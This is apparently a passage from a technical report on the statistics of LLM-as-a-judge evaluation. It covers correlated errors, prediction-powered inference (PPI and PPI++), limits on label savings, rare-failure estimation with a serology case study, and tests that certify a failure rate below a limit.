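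If 50 fails come from ten conversations, five from each, and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, and the 50 fails give only as much information as about 23 independent ones. For a TNR of 0.80, the margin of error grows from 11 percentage points to 16. Labelling one fail from each of 50 conversations keeps it at 11.

The correlation can be much higher than 0.3. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied programs that check mathematical answers against a key. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered each question eight times, which gave 24,998 groups. The checkers' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a group, so eight answers gave about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units and 0.69 for answers with square roots. These figures come from rule-based checkers and repeated answers to the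 same question, so they don't transfer directly to an LLM judge reading conversations. A team can estimate ρ for its own judge once it has a few dozen groups with at least two labels each.

When the team splits the labeled replies into tuning and test sets, it should also keep each conversation within one set. If replies from one conversation appear in both, the team may fix the judge's errors on that conversation and then count the improvement as general accuracy.

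### Kim's two-stage design

A team that only wants the pass rate doesn't need a target number of labels for each class. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes a method in which the judge first rates all N outputs, then people rate a random subset of n. The team uses the judge's ratings to predict the human rating of every output, then adjusts the average prediction by the average error in the human-rated subset. Because the team controls which outputs people rate, the estimate remains valid even if the predictions are poor. Kim offers this as an alternative to the common practice of checking a judge on a convenient sample and then discarding the human labels, which the paper criticises.

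To plan such a study, the team first decides how many human ratings it would need without a judge, n*. It then chooses n and N so that:

n* = n / [1 − R²(1 − n/N)]

R² is the squared correlation between the human ratings and the predictions. Kim writes the formula in terms of variances, and this rearrangement matches the effective sample size that Arawjo uses. The table shows how many human ratings are needed with a judge to match the precision of 200 human ratings without one.

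| R² | N = 400 | N = 2,000 | N unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.375 | 154 | 130 | 125 |
| 0.10 | 190 | 182 | 180 |

The last column is the minimum number of human ratings needed, n*(1 − R²), however many judge ratings are added. Kim's main example uses an R² of 0.70, which is optimistic for many judges. The example judge has an R² of only 0.375 on a system with a true pass rate of 0.857, so it would save 70 of 200 human ratings, compared with 135 at an R² of 0.70.

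Kim advises collecting more human ratings where the judge predicts them poorly. In one example, the judge predicts human ratings with an R² of 0.80 for one group of 500 outputs and 0.30 for another 500. Matching the precision of 200 human ratings takes at least 94 ratings, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. A poor division, with 150 from the first group and 45 from the second, takes more than twice as many ratings for the same precision. If human ratings vary equally in both groups, the best share to rate in each group is proportional to √(1 − R²).

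Dividing the outputs into groups saves only a modest number of ratings over a single random sample, which would need about 101 in this example. Across the cases Kim examined, the saving reached 12.9% with R² values of 0.80 and 0.10, but was barely 2% with 0.60 and 0.30. Grouping is worthwhile mainly when a team already knows that its judge is reliable on one kind of output and nearly useless on another.

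The formula also depends on R², which the team has to estimate from a pilot. If the pilot estimate is 0.70 but the true value is 0.50, 65 human ratings and 2,000 judge ratings will give the precision of about 126 human ratings instead of 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low R², or calculating n for a range of plausible values.

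## When a judge improves on the human labels alone

In the running example, the corrected estimate is less precise than the share of passes among the 100 human labels, even though it also uses 10,000 verdicts. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) and its refinement, PPI++, combine the same data differently.

| Method | Estimated true pass rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.900 | 0.030 |
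| Corrected estimate | 0.857 | 0.047 |
| PPI | 0.870 | 0.033 |
| PPI++ | 0.887 | 0.025 |

Only PPI++ gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. Both PPI and PPI++ assume that the team drew the calibration set at random from the same outputs as the judged-only set, and their estimates can be badly wrong if it did not.

### PPI: subtracting the judge's average error

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced PPI in 2023. It treats the judge as a black box and never calculates a TPR or a TNR. The true pass rate equals the judge's acceptance rate minus the judge's average error, and each part can come from the dataset that measures it best:

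1. Take the raw pass rate from the judged-only set, 0.80.
2. On the calibration set, subtract the share that people passed from the share that the judge accepted: 0.83 − 0.90 = −0.07.
3. Subtract this average error from the raw pass rate: 0.80 + 0.07 = 0.87.

The variance also has two parts, p(1 − p)/N for the raw pass rate and the variance of the judge's errors divided by m, the number of human labels. An error is +1 when the judge accepts a fail (2 outputs), −1 when it rejects a pass (9 outputs) and 0 when it is correct (the other 89). The variance of these values is 0.11 − 0.07² = 0.105, so the standard error is √(0.16/10,000 + 0.105/100) = 0.033.

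The human labels have a variance of 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. The judge's errors vary more than the labels do, so 100 labels give a slightly less precise estimate of the judge's average error, which PPI needs, than of the average label. PPI beats the human labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough that its errors vary less than the labels do.

### PPI++: giving the verdicts less weight

PPI counts every rejection as a full fail until the error term corrects it, but people passed 9 of the 17 outputs that the example judge rejected. PPI++ scales down the verdicts by a weight, λ:

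θ = share people passed + λ × (raw pass rate − judge's acceptance rate on the calibration set)

Setting λ = 0 gives the estimate from the human labels alone, and λ = 1 gives PPI. The judge accepted 83% of the calibration set but 80% of the judged-only set, which suggests that the calibration set contains, by chance, slightly better outputs than average. The estimate should therefore be a little below 0.90, by an amount that depends on λ. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ because the two acceptance rates have the same expected value under random sampling.

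Chen and colleagues give the variance for a fixed λ:

θ(1 − θ)/m + λ² × p(1 − p) × (1/N + 1/m) − 2λC/m

C is the covariance between human labels and verdicts, which is the share of outputs that both accept minus the product of the two acceptance rates. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight:

λ = C / [p(1 − p)(1 + m/N)]

On the calibration set, C is 0.81 − 0.90 × 0.83 = 0.063 and the variance of the verdicts is 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.141, so λ is 0.44. The estimate is 0.90 + 0.44 × (0.80 − 0.83) = 0.887.

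People passed 81 of the 83 outputs the judge accepted (98%) and 9 of the 17 it rejected (53%). An output the judge accepted was therefore 45 percentage points more likely to pass, and the weight λ is this difference with a small adjustment for the size of the judged-only set. Applying the two shares directly to the 10,000 verdicts gives the same answer: 0.80 × 0.976 + 0.20 × 0.529 = 0.887.

Substituting the best λ into the variance gives:

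Var(θ) = [θ(1 − θ)/m] × [1 − ρ² × N/(N + m)]

Here ρ² is the squared correlation between verdicts and human labels, the R² in Kim's planning formula. The two-by-two table gives ρ² = (81 × 8 − 9 × 2)² / (90 × 10 × 83 × 17) = 0.31. At that value, 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts give an estimate as precise as about 145 human labels alone would. With unlimited verdicts, an estimate from n human labels would match the precision of one from n/(1 − ρ²) human labels alone.

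ρ² depends on the system as well as on the judge. With a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.80, it is 0.50 for a system with a 50% pass rate, 0.31 at 90% and 0.20 at 95%. The most that one label can be worth falls accordingly, from about 2 labels to 1.25.

### What the corrected estimate leaves out

The team drew the labeled sample at random, so its split of 90 passes and 10 fails is evidence about θ. The corrected estimate doesn't use this evidence. Its formula takes only the TPR, the TNR and p, and would give the same answer if the team had deliberately collected 90 passes and 10 fails.

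One way to restore that evidence is to average the two estimates, weighting each by one over its variance. These weights are suitable because the error in the human pass share is essentially unrelated to the errors in the TPR and TNR. The human pass share gets 71% of the weight and the corrected estimate gets 29%. The average is 0.888 with a standard error of 0.025, nearly identical to the PPI++ result.

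The match is expected. Chen and colleagues also derive a joint maximum likelihood estimate, which is the combination of θ, TPR and TNR that makes all the data, including the human pass share, most probable. For large samples, its variance equals that of this weighted average, and they prove that PPI++ with the best λ reaches the same variance. For the example, maximum likelihood gives θ = 0.887, TPR = 0.88 and TNR = 0.83. It adjusts both of the judge's rates slightly to fit both the raw pass rate of 0.80 and the human pass share of 0.90.

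A Bayesian analysis can do the same thing. The earlier integral for the posterior of θ used a uniform prior on θ. Von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues, in their 2022 work on automated metrics, replace that prior with the posterior from the human labels, which is Beta(91, 11) here. This doesn't count any evidence twice, because the split between passes and fails informs θ, while the judge's verdicts within each class inform the TPR and TNR. Including the human pass share narrows the 95% interval for θ from 0.70–0.96 to about 0.83–0.93. The human labels alone give 0.83–0.94, so the judge adds little.

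*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) presents a version of PPI that randomly draws the judge's average score and average error from separate posteriors. The resulting intervals are virtually identical to those of standard PPI, but a team can change the estimator without deriving a new variance formula.

### How many labels it takes to detect a two-point difference

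Von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues used the mixed posterior to calculate the smallest measurable difference between two systems with pass rates around 0.60. The PPI++ variance formula reproduces their figures to within half a percentage point, except for the most accurate metric with 100 human labels. The formula can therefore be solved for the number of human labels per system needed to detect a difference of two points, which is about 4,600 without any automated ratings.

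| Metric's TPR and TNR | With 10,000 automated ratings | With 100,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 4,100 | 3,920 | 3,900 |
| 0.90 | 2,230 | 1,750 | 1,700 |
| 0.99 | 330 | 200 | 190 |

A metric that is right 70% of the time saves at most 15% of the labels. One that is right 90% of the time saves up to 63%, but each system still needs 1,700 labels. The bottom row is too optimistic because a sample of 200 would contain only about two of the metric's errors. With 100 labels and 100,000 ratings, the formula gives a measurable difference of 2.8 points for this metric, but the mixed posterior gives 4.5.

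### PPI against the corrected estimate

In the example, PPI did worse than the human labels alone but better than the corrected estimate. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a lower variance than the corrected estimate in large samples whenever the calibration set is a random sample, J is positive and the judge is imperfect.

The proof breaks the difference between the two variances into a part from the judged-only set and a part from the calibration set. The judged-only set contributes p(1 − p)/(N × J²) to the corrected estimate's variance and p(1 − p)/N to PPI's. The first is larger because J is below 1 for an imperfect judge. The calibration part takes more algebra, but it is also smaller for PPI for every combination of θ, TPR and TNR.

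They also ran simulations with 2,000 outputs, true pass rates from 0.1 to 0.9, and judges whose TPR and TNR were each 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. People labelled a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the outputs. For every method except the uncorrected raw score, the 90% intervals contained the true pass rate about 90% of the time or more. When the TPR and TNR were equal, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. For the weakest judge, with both rates at 0.6, the corrected estimate's intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

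With 20 labels, the corrected estimate was also noticeably biased. The rarer class might contain about three of the 20 outputs, and the estimated rate for that class was typically off by 0.3. Maximum likelihood gave slightly wider intervals than PPI++, but their coverage was closer to 90%, so it is a reasonable choice for very small calibration sets.

The simulated judges were weak, and the corrected estimate's disadvantage shrinks as judges improve. For a judge with a TPR and TNR of 0.95, a system with a 50% pass rate, and a very large judged-only set, the corrected estimate's standard error is only about 11% higher than that of PPI++.

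Chen and colleagues then used human votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. Each calibration set was a random 10% of 414 to 494 comparisons. Over 1,000 random splits, the average widths of the 90% intervals were:

| Method | Average interval width |
|---|---|
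| Corrected estimate | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| PPI | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| PPI++ and maximum likelihood | 0.27 to 0.30 |

The comparison omits the simplest alternative, an estimate from the human labels alone. With 41 to 49 labels, the usual formula would give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. PPI++ was clearly the better way to use these judges, but the results contain no evidence that it improved on this simpler estimate.

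### How accurate the judge has to be

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a condition for the corrected estimate to beat the human labels alone. It assumes a randomly drawn calibration set, unlimited verdicts, and a judge whose TPR and TNR are both q. The corrected estimate then has a variance of q(1 − q)/[m(2q − 1)²], compared with θ(1 − θ)/m for the human labels. With many labels, it has the lower variance if:

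θ(1 − θ) ≥ q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)²

| True pass rate | Minimum TPR and TNR |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.854 |
| 0.80 | 0.890 |
| 0.90 | 0.929 |
| 0.95 | 0.958 |
| 0.99 | 0.990 |

No judge below 0.854 improves on the human labels alone, whatever the pass rate. The requirement rises for good systems because human labels that are nearly all passes already have little variance, so they are hard to improve on.

A small calibration set raises the minimum requirement, because the number of labels in each class varies by chance. Lee and colleagues add a term for this variation. With 100 labels, a 50% pass rate and 95% probability, the term raises the minimum from 0.854 to about 0.88. For a 90% pass rate, their guarantee does not cover a calibration set of 100 labels.

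For judges with unequal rates, the same comparison depends only on ρ². The corrected estimate beats the human labels if ρ² is above 0.5, assuming random sampling and unlimited verdicts. The example judge's ρ² is 0.31, well below that threshold.

PPI++ has no such threshold in large samples, because λ approaches zero when the judge is useless, and the estimate approaches the one from human labels alone. If the corrected estimate makes each human label worth e labels, PPI++ makes it worth 1 + e. PPI++ can therefore benefit from a judge that is too weak for the correction formula.

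### An audit of 56 model pairs

Choi and colleagues tested how often real judges reach the threshold. Eight models answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, and each model judged the other seven models' answers. This gave 56 pairs of judge and answering model and more than 413,000 verdicts, with the answer key in place of human labels. They repeated the test with eight models on 1,000 questions from MMMU-Pro, which adds images.

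For each pair, they calculated label efficiency, which is the number of human labels needed without a judge divided by the number the corrected estimate needs for the same precision. They assumed unlimited judge verdicts and the best split of labels between passes and fails, both of which favour the judge. Even so, efficiency was above 1 for only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro and for none on MMMU-Pro.

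The efficiency was 0.25 when Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, the case with 84% agreement that needed four times as many labels. The highest efficiency was 1.45, when GPT-5.5 judged Llama-3.1-8B, a small and much weaker model, and agreed with the key on 89% of its answers. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of correct answers but also 40% of incorrect ones, so J was 0.44.

These figures apply to the corrected estimate, so they understate what the judges could contribute through PPI++. With an efficiency of 0.25, PPI++ could make each human label worth up to about 1.25 labels, a saving of at most a fifth. For the best pair, the limit is about 2.45 labels, a saving of at most 59%. A judge that looks harmful under the correction formula can therefore still reduce the number of human labels needed.

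### When verdicts cost money

Choi and colleagues also compare total costs. For the cheapest mix of labels and verdicts, the corrected estimate costs less than human labels alone if:

(√A + √(D × verdict cost / label cost))² < θ(1 − θ)

A measures the uncertainty from the human labels and equals [θ√(TPR(1 − TPR)) + (1 − θ)√(TNR(1 − TNR))]² / J². D measures the uncertainty from the verdicts and equals p(1 − p)/J². The desired precision does not appear because tightening it raises both costs by the same factor.

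If A is larger than θ(1 − θ), the judge isn't worth using even if its verdicts are free. This is true of the example judge at a true pass rate of 0.857, where A is 0.20 and θ(1 − θ) is 0.12, and of 50 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro.

The other six pairs each have a break-even price, the cost of a human label above which the judge saves money. At list prices from October 10, 2026, the break-even price was about $0.09 for GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, and about $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 and $21.55 for the others. It is highest for pairs that barely pass the efficiency test, because the team has to buy a very large number of verdicts for a tiny saving in labels. Screening costs would raise all six prices.

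The same optimisation gives a looser condition for PPI++, which saves money if a verdict costs less than (1 − √(1 − ρ²))²/ρ² times as much as a human label. That limit is about 9% of the cost of a label with the example's ρ² of 0.31, and about 1% with a ρ² of 0.05.

### The factor-of-two limit

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that no unbiased estimator using the same human labels and pass/fail verdicts has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best λ. Any such method can therefore increase the effective number of human labels by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²).

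They then show that this value is at most 2 if the judge agrees with people on at least half of the outputs and its agreement rate is no higher than the system's pass rate. In that case, ρ² is at most 0.5, and even unlimited verdicts can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The example meets this condition, since the judge agrees with people on 89% of the calibration set and people passed 90% of it.

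If a judge has a positive J and its agreement is no higher than the pass rate, ρ² is at most 0.5. Such a judge makes at least as many errors as the system has fails, so at least half of the outputs it rejects are really passes, as with 9 of the 17 in the example. The pass share among accepted outputs is at most 1, so it exceeds the pass share among rejected outputs by at most 0.5. Multiplying that difference by J, which is at most 1, gives ρ².

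The limit therefore applies to any judge that doesn't beat a worthless accept-everything judge on agreement. Beating that judge is very hard on good systems. For systems that mostly fail, the same argument applies to a judge that does no better than rejecting everything.

Dorner and colleagues are most concerned with new models that are better than their judges. If judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, such a judge will be wrong at least as often as the model it judges, and the limit applies. That assumption is plausible for exam questions, where the judge needs to know the answer. It is less plausible when the judge has a reference answer or only has to check something simple, such as whether a reply includes a refund amount. A weaker model can then judge a stronger one well, and larger reductions in the number of human labels are possible.

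Their experiments used the exam benchmark MMLU and MT-Bench, a test of chatbot replies. On MMLU, the value of a label stayed below 2 for all three judges (GPT-4, a Claude Sonnet model and Llama 3 70B), except when strong judges marked the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof does not depend on them. GPT-5.5's result on Llama-3.1-8B in the 2026 audit fits the MMLU exception because a strong judge was marking a weak system.

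Savings can fall anywhere between zero and the limit. A judge that accepted a random 90% of outputs would agree with people 82% of the time on a system with a 90% pass rate, and its raw pass rate would be exactly right. The judge would still save no labels, because the team couldn't know the raw pass rate was right without measuring θ some other way.

Asking the judge for a probability instead of a verdict helps somewhat. Dorner and colleagues used the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each answer, and this consistently raised the value of a label. The value rose slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, which is about five points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

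### Savings in simulations and in a real evaluation

Arawjo measured label savings in simulations for evalstats, a Python package released with the September 2026 paper. He compared hypothesis tests that used PPI++ with the same tests on human labels alone, and calculated how many labels the human-only tests would need for equal statistical power. At a ρ² of 0.4, each label used with PPI++ was equivalent to 1.57 labels in a human-only test on average, and 1.36 in the least favourable case. At 0.6, it was equivalent to about 2.3. At 0.2, the least favourable case gave 1.06, a gain that hardly justifies building a judge.

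Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. For pass/fail labels, these thresholds correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6 and 0.43. The example judge falls between them, with a ρ² of 0.31 and a kappa of 0.53. It adds as much precision as 45 more labels would, and whether that is useful depends mostly on whether the team needs the judge for something else anyway.

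The theory behind PPI++ assumes that λ is known, but in practice it is estimated from the same few labels as everything else. Arawjo cites work by Benjamin Eyre and David Madras showing that PPI can do worse than human labels alone when labels are very scarce. The package therefore pulls λ towards a more stable value, accounts for the uncertainty in λ, and reports no PPI results when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

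PPI can also understate uncertainty when the judge agrees with every human label in a small sample, and evalstats does not yet guard against this. Suppose the judge agrees with people on all 30 labelled outputs and accepts 80% of 10,000 others. Because the labelled sample contains no errors to correct, PPI gives an estimate of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.004. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary outputs to the labelled set, one that people failed but the judge accepted and one that people passed but the judge rejected. This keeps the estimate at 0.80 but raises the standard error to 0.044.

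A weak judge added little to the human labels in a study of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before answering. The study, *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026), started with 200 human-labelled answers from Apertus 8B, a small open model, to questions that require combining facts from two Wikipedia articles. It then added answers judged only by GPT-4o-mini, which had a TPR of 0.88 but a TNR of 0.57, and combined the two kinds of data in a Bayesian model.

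| Judged-only answers added | Width of 95% interval for share correct | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.023 |
| 500 | 0.118 | 0.024 |
| 5,000 | 0.115 | 0.023 |

About 35 more human labels would have narrowed the interval by the same amount, from 0.125 to 0.115. The judge's two rates imply a ρ² of about 0.17 for this system. With 5,000 verdicts, the PPI++ formula then predicts a width of 0.114, close to the actual 0.115. A team could therefore have used the 200 labelled answers to predict this small gain before paying for any of the other verdicts.

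## Rare failures and tests against a failure limit

Suppose 1% of a system's outputs are fails. A judge rejects 80% of the fails and wrongly rejects 2% of the passes, so its TNR is 0.80, its TPR is 0.98 and its J is 0.78. This is a better judge than the one in the running example. Out of 10,000 outputs, it rejects 80 of the 100 fails and 198 of the 9,900 passes. It therefore rejects 278 outputs, or 2.8% of the total, and 71% of those rejections are wrong.

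The correction formula handles this if the judge's rates are exact. For the failure rate, it becomes:

failure rate = (share rejected − false-rejection rate) / J

The false-rejection rate is 1 − TPR, the share of passes that the judge rejects. Here the formula gives (0.0278 − 0.02) / 0.78 = 0.01. Because it subtracts one small number from another of similar size, a small error in the false-rejection rate is large compared with the answer.

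### Why labelled passes matter most

In a sample of 200 labelled passes, this judge would wrongly reject about four. The standard error of the false-rejection rate is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 200), or about one percentage point. Multiplying by the slope, 0.99/0.78, shows that this source alone gives the estimated failure rate a standard error of 1.3 points, which is more than the failure rate itself. With four wrong rejections in 200, the 95% beta interval for the false-rejection rate runs from 0.8% to 5.0%. The estimated failure rate would be 2.5% if the false-rejection rate were 0.8%, and negative if the false-rejection rate were above 2.8%.

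Cutting that contribution to 0.2 points takes about 8,000 labelled passes. A random sample of about 2,500 human labels would give the same standard error without a judge. Using the judge with PPI++ could reduce the 2,500 to about 1,900, so the judge is still somewhat useful, but the correction formula doesn't provide that saving.

The team uses the labelled passes to estimate how many rejections are false, and subtracts those. It then uses the labelled fails to estimate what share of failures the judge misses, and scales up the remainder to account for them. The table keeps the share rejected at 2.78% and varies the rates the team puts into the formula.

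| False-rejection rate | TNR | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.80 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 0.80 | 2.3% |
| 2.5% | 0.80 | 0.4% |
| 2% | 0.60 | 1.3% |
| 2% | 0.95 | 0.8% |

Half a point of error in the false-rejection rate changes the estimated failure rate more than 20 points of error in the TNR. Even if the team estimated the TNR from only ten labelled fails, its uncertainty would add just 0.16 points to the standard error, about an eighth of what the uncertainty from the 200 labelled passes adds. With no labelled fails, the team could still calculate a lower bound on the failure rate. J can't exceed 1, so the failure rate is at least the share rejected minus the false-rejection rate, or about 0.8% here.

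A judge with fewer false rejections needs far fewer labels. If the false-rejection rate were 0.1% instead of 2%, about 380 labelled passes would bring their contribution to the uncertainty down to 0.2 points. The corrected estimate would beat random human labels on this system only if the judge wrongly rejected fewer than about one pass in 200.

### False alarms in a school product

Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe this problem at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and students. Each of its judges looks for one kind of failure, such as a false claim or a mishandled crisis. A second model re-examined 140,000 failures that the judges had flagged over six months and confirmed only 6% of them.

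The team then ran 21 of the judges on 2,482 synthetic test cases. The judges raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 were real failures, giving a false-rejection rate of about 7.6% across about 52,000 verdicts. After the team changed the judge models, softened the criteria and ran most judges several times per output, 88 flags remained, of which 43 were real failures, and the false-rejection rate fell to about 0.09%. The comparison is rough because the team tuned the judges on the same test cases and checked the two sets of flags by different procedures.

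Under the new rule, an output fails only if every run of the judge fails it. If the judge in the 1% example made independent errors on each run, requiring three failed runs would lower its false rejection rate from 2% to one in 125,000, and the share of bad outputs it catches from 80% to 51%. Repeated runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so both figures would fall by less. A team that uses such a rule has to measure the TPR and TNR of the combined verdict.

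To check that the judges still caught severe failures, Rohlfs and colleagues wrote 570 blatant ones, between 12 and 79 for each judge, and the judges caught them all. The Clopper–Pearson lower limit for a judge's catch rate is only 73.5% if it caught 12 out of 12, and 95.4% if it caught 79 out of 79. Because these failures were synthetic, the catch rate on real ones could be much lower.

### The Santa Clara antibody survey

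A well-documented case of this problem is a COVID-19 antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California. In April 2020, a Stanford team tested 3,330 residents, and 50 tested positive. After adjusting for demographics, the team reported that 2.5% to 4.2% of the county had been infected, which was 50 to 85 times the official case count. At that infection rate, the virus would have killed 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected, compared with estimates of 0.5% to 1% from areas with outbreaks.

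A past infection corresponds to a fail here, and a positive test to a rejection. The evidence on the test's errors came from blood samples whose status was already known:

| | Number tested | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Survey participants | 3,330 | 50 |
| People known not to have had the virus | 401 | 2 |
| People known to have had it | 122 | 103 |

Two false positives in 401 is a rate of 0.5%. At that rate, about 17 of the 50 positive results would be false, and the corrected infection rate would be 1.2% before any demographic adjustment. At a false-positive rate of 1.5%, all 50 would be false. The beta posterior for the rate has a 95% interval from about 0.15% to 1.8%, which includes 1.5%, so the positive results could all be false.

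Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the survey with uniform priors on the infection rate and the test's two accuracy rates. They fitted all three rows of counts together, much as the Bayesian integral for θ does. Their 95% interval for the infection rate was 0 to 1.8%. This is the shortest interval that holds 95% of the posterior probability. They used it instead of an equal-tailed interval because the posterior is asymmetric and cut off at zero.

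Under the variance formula, the 401 known negatives account for about 72% of the variance in the estimated infection rate, the 3,330 survey results for 27% and the 122 known positives for 1%. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) uses a different method and similarly finds that the result barely depends on the test's detection rate when that rate is between 80% and 95%, but depends heavily on the false-positive rate.

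The Stanford team revised its analysis later that month with data from 13 studies of known negatives and three of known positives. Its new interval was 0.7% to 1.8% without demographic weighting, according to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*. The revision assumed the test had the same error rates in every study, which was inconsistent with the data. When Gelman and Carpenter let the rates vary between studies, with weak priors on how much they vary, the interval became 0 to 16%.

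The upper limit of 16% looks far too high when only 1.5% of participants tested positive. Three studies of known positives give little information about how much the detection rate varies, so the model allowed rates as low as 6.5%. The rare class hardly mattered when the detection rate was roughly known, but it can be the main influence on the upper limit when that rate is uncertain. A stronger prior, which assumed that the rates differ only moderately between studies, gave an interval of 0.1% to 2.1%. Gelman and Carpenter concluded that the data were consistent with the original claims and also with almost no infections.

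Even 401 labels in the common class are too few for the usual normal approximation. DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence*, simulated surveys with about the same sample sizes and rates. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true infection rate 90.4% of the time with the variance formula and 89.5% with a bootstrap. Coverage dropped sharply with fewer known negatives or a lower share of positive tests. A more cautious method computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for each of the three rates and takes the lowest and highest infection rates those intervals allow. The resulting intervals contained the true rate in practically every simulation but were 46% longer.

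### Testing whether the failure rate is below a limit

A team deciding whether to release a system may not need a precise failure rate, only good evidence that the rate is below some limit, L. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose a test for this that uses a judge and a small calibration set. The test assumes that the failure rate is at or above L, and certifies the system only if the data provide strong evidence against that assumption. The aim is that a system with a failure rate of L or higher will be certified no more than 5% of the time.

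1. Convert the limit on failures into a limit on rejections: L′ = (1 − TPR) + J × L. This is the share of outputs the judge would reject if the failure rate were exactly L.
2. Lower it to allow for uncertainty: threshold = L′ − 1.645 × √[L′(1 − L′)/N + L² × TNR(1 − TNR)/n0 + (1 − L)² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n1].
3. Certify the system if the judge rejects a smaller share of the judged-only set than the threshold.

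The three terms under the square root are the sampling variances from the verdicts, the labelled fails and the labelled passes. They match the terms in the variance formula for θ, except that they use the failure limit instead of the system's actual failure rate. The paper treats a failure as the positive class, so its TPR is the TNR in this report.

Take the system with a 1% failure rate, a limit of 3% and 10,000 verdicts. The converted limit is 0.02 + 0.78 × 0.03 = 4.34%. If the estimated rates happen to be exactly right, the judge rejects 2.78% of outputs and the result depends on the number of labels:

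| Calibration set | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 200 passes, 10 fails | 2.6% | Not certified |
| 2,000 passes, 10 fails | 3.5% | Certified |
| Judge's rates known exactly | 4.0% | Certified |

With 200 labelled passes, the test can't certify this system even though its failure rate is a third of the limit.

### When the judge beats human labels alone

The alternative is to test the share of fails in a random human-labelled sample directly. Feng and colleagues prove that, for large samples, the judge-based test is more likely to certify a system that deserves it if and only if:

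J² > [L² × TNR(1 − TNR)/(1 − θ) + (1 − L)² × TPR(1 − TPR)/θ] / [θ(1 − θ)]

If the failure rate equals the limit, this reduces to the condition under which the corrected estimate beats human labels alone, a ρ² above 0.5. Otherwise, the bar rises as the failure rate falls further below the limit. For a judge whose TPR and TNR are equal, the minimum is:

| True failure rate | Limit | Minimum TPR and TNR |
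|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 0.89 |
| 10% | 25% | 0.94 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.96 |
| 1% | 3% | 0.991 |

The condition assumes that the calibration set contains each class in its natural proportion. If the set happens to contain fewer fails than expected, the judge has to be even better.

Feng and colleagues also prove that estimating the judge's rates always reduces power, the chance of certifying a system whose failure rate is below the limit. They call this loss the "Oracle Gap". A large judged-only set removes almost all the uncertainty when the rates are known, but the precision floor remains if they have to be estimated. The figures below come from applying the paper's formulas to its main simulation setting (a 25% limit, 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts) for a system that fails 15% of the time.

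| Judge's TPR and TNR | Power, rates known | Power, rates estimated | Power, human labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | about 100% | 42% | 79% |
| 0.90 | about 100% | 82% | 79% |
| 0.95 | about 100% | 99% | 79% |

A judge with both rates at 0.80 would be excellent for this purpose if the team knew those rates, but if the team has to estimate them from 100 labels, using the judge is worse than using no judge.

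### Results on toxic comments and unsafe replies

Feng and colleagues ran the test on three public datasets, repeating each experiment 1,000 times with fresh samples. Two of them, Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive, contain human-labelled comments and tweets. Small models from the Qwen and LLaMA families classified each text, and larger models judged the classifications. A failure was a wrong classification. In the third dataset, SafeRLHF, the outputs were replies from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, and a failure was an unsafe reply.

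False certifications stayed at about 5% or below on all three. The judge-based test had considerably more power than human labels alone when the judge was accurate, and it did better when the classifier was weaker. Both patterns agree with the condition above, since a weaker classifier has a higher failure rate. PPI usually had more power than the judge-based test, especially with poor judges, but neither came close to the power available with known rates. PPI is therefore the better default for a team that only wants a decision. Feng and colleagues defend their test mainly as a diagnostic, because its formula shows how good a judge must be to be worth using.

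On Jigsaw, counting a failure only when two prompts both gave a fail verdict produced better error rates than either prompt alone, and it gave the test its highest power. This fits the fact that, when failures are rare, removing false rejections helps the test more than catching a few extra failures.

Outside knowledge about the judge can recover some of the lost power. Feng and colleagues restricted the estimated rates to a plausible range, such as above 0.5, and found the largest gains with fewer than 50 labels. But if the true rates lie outside that range, the test may certify too many bad systems.

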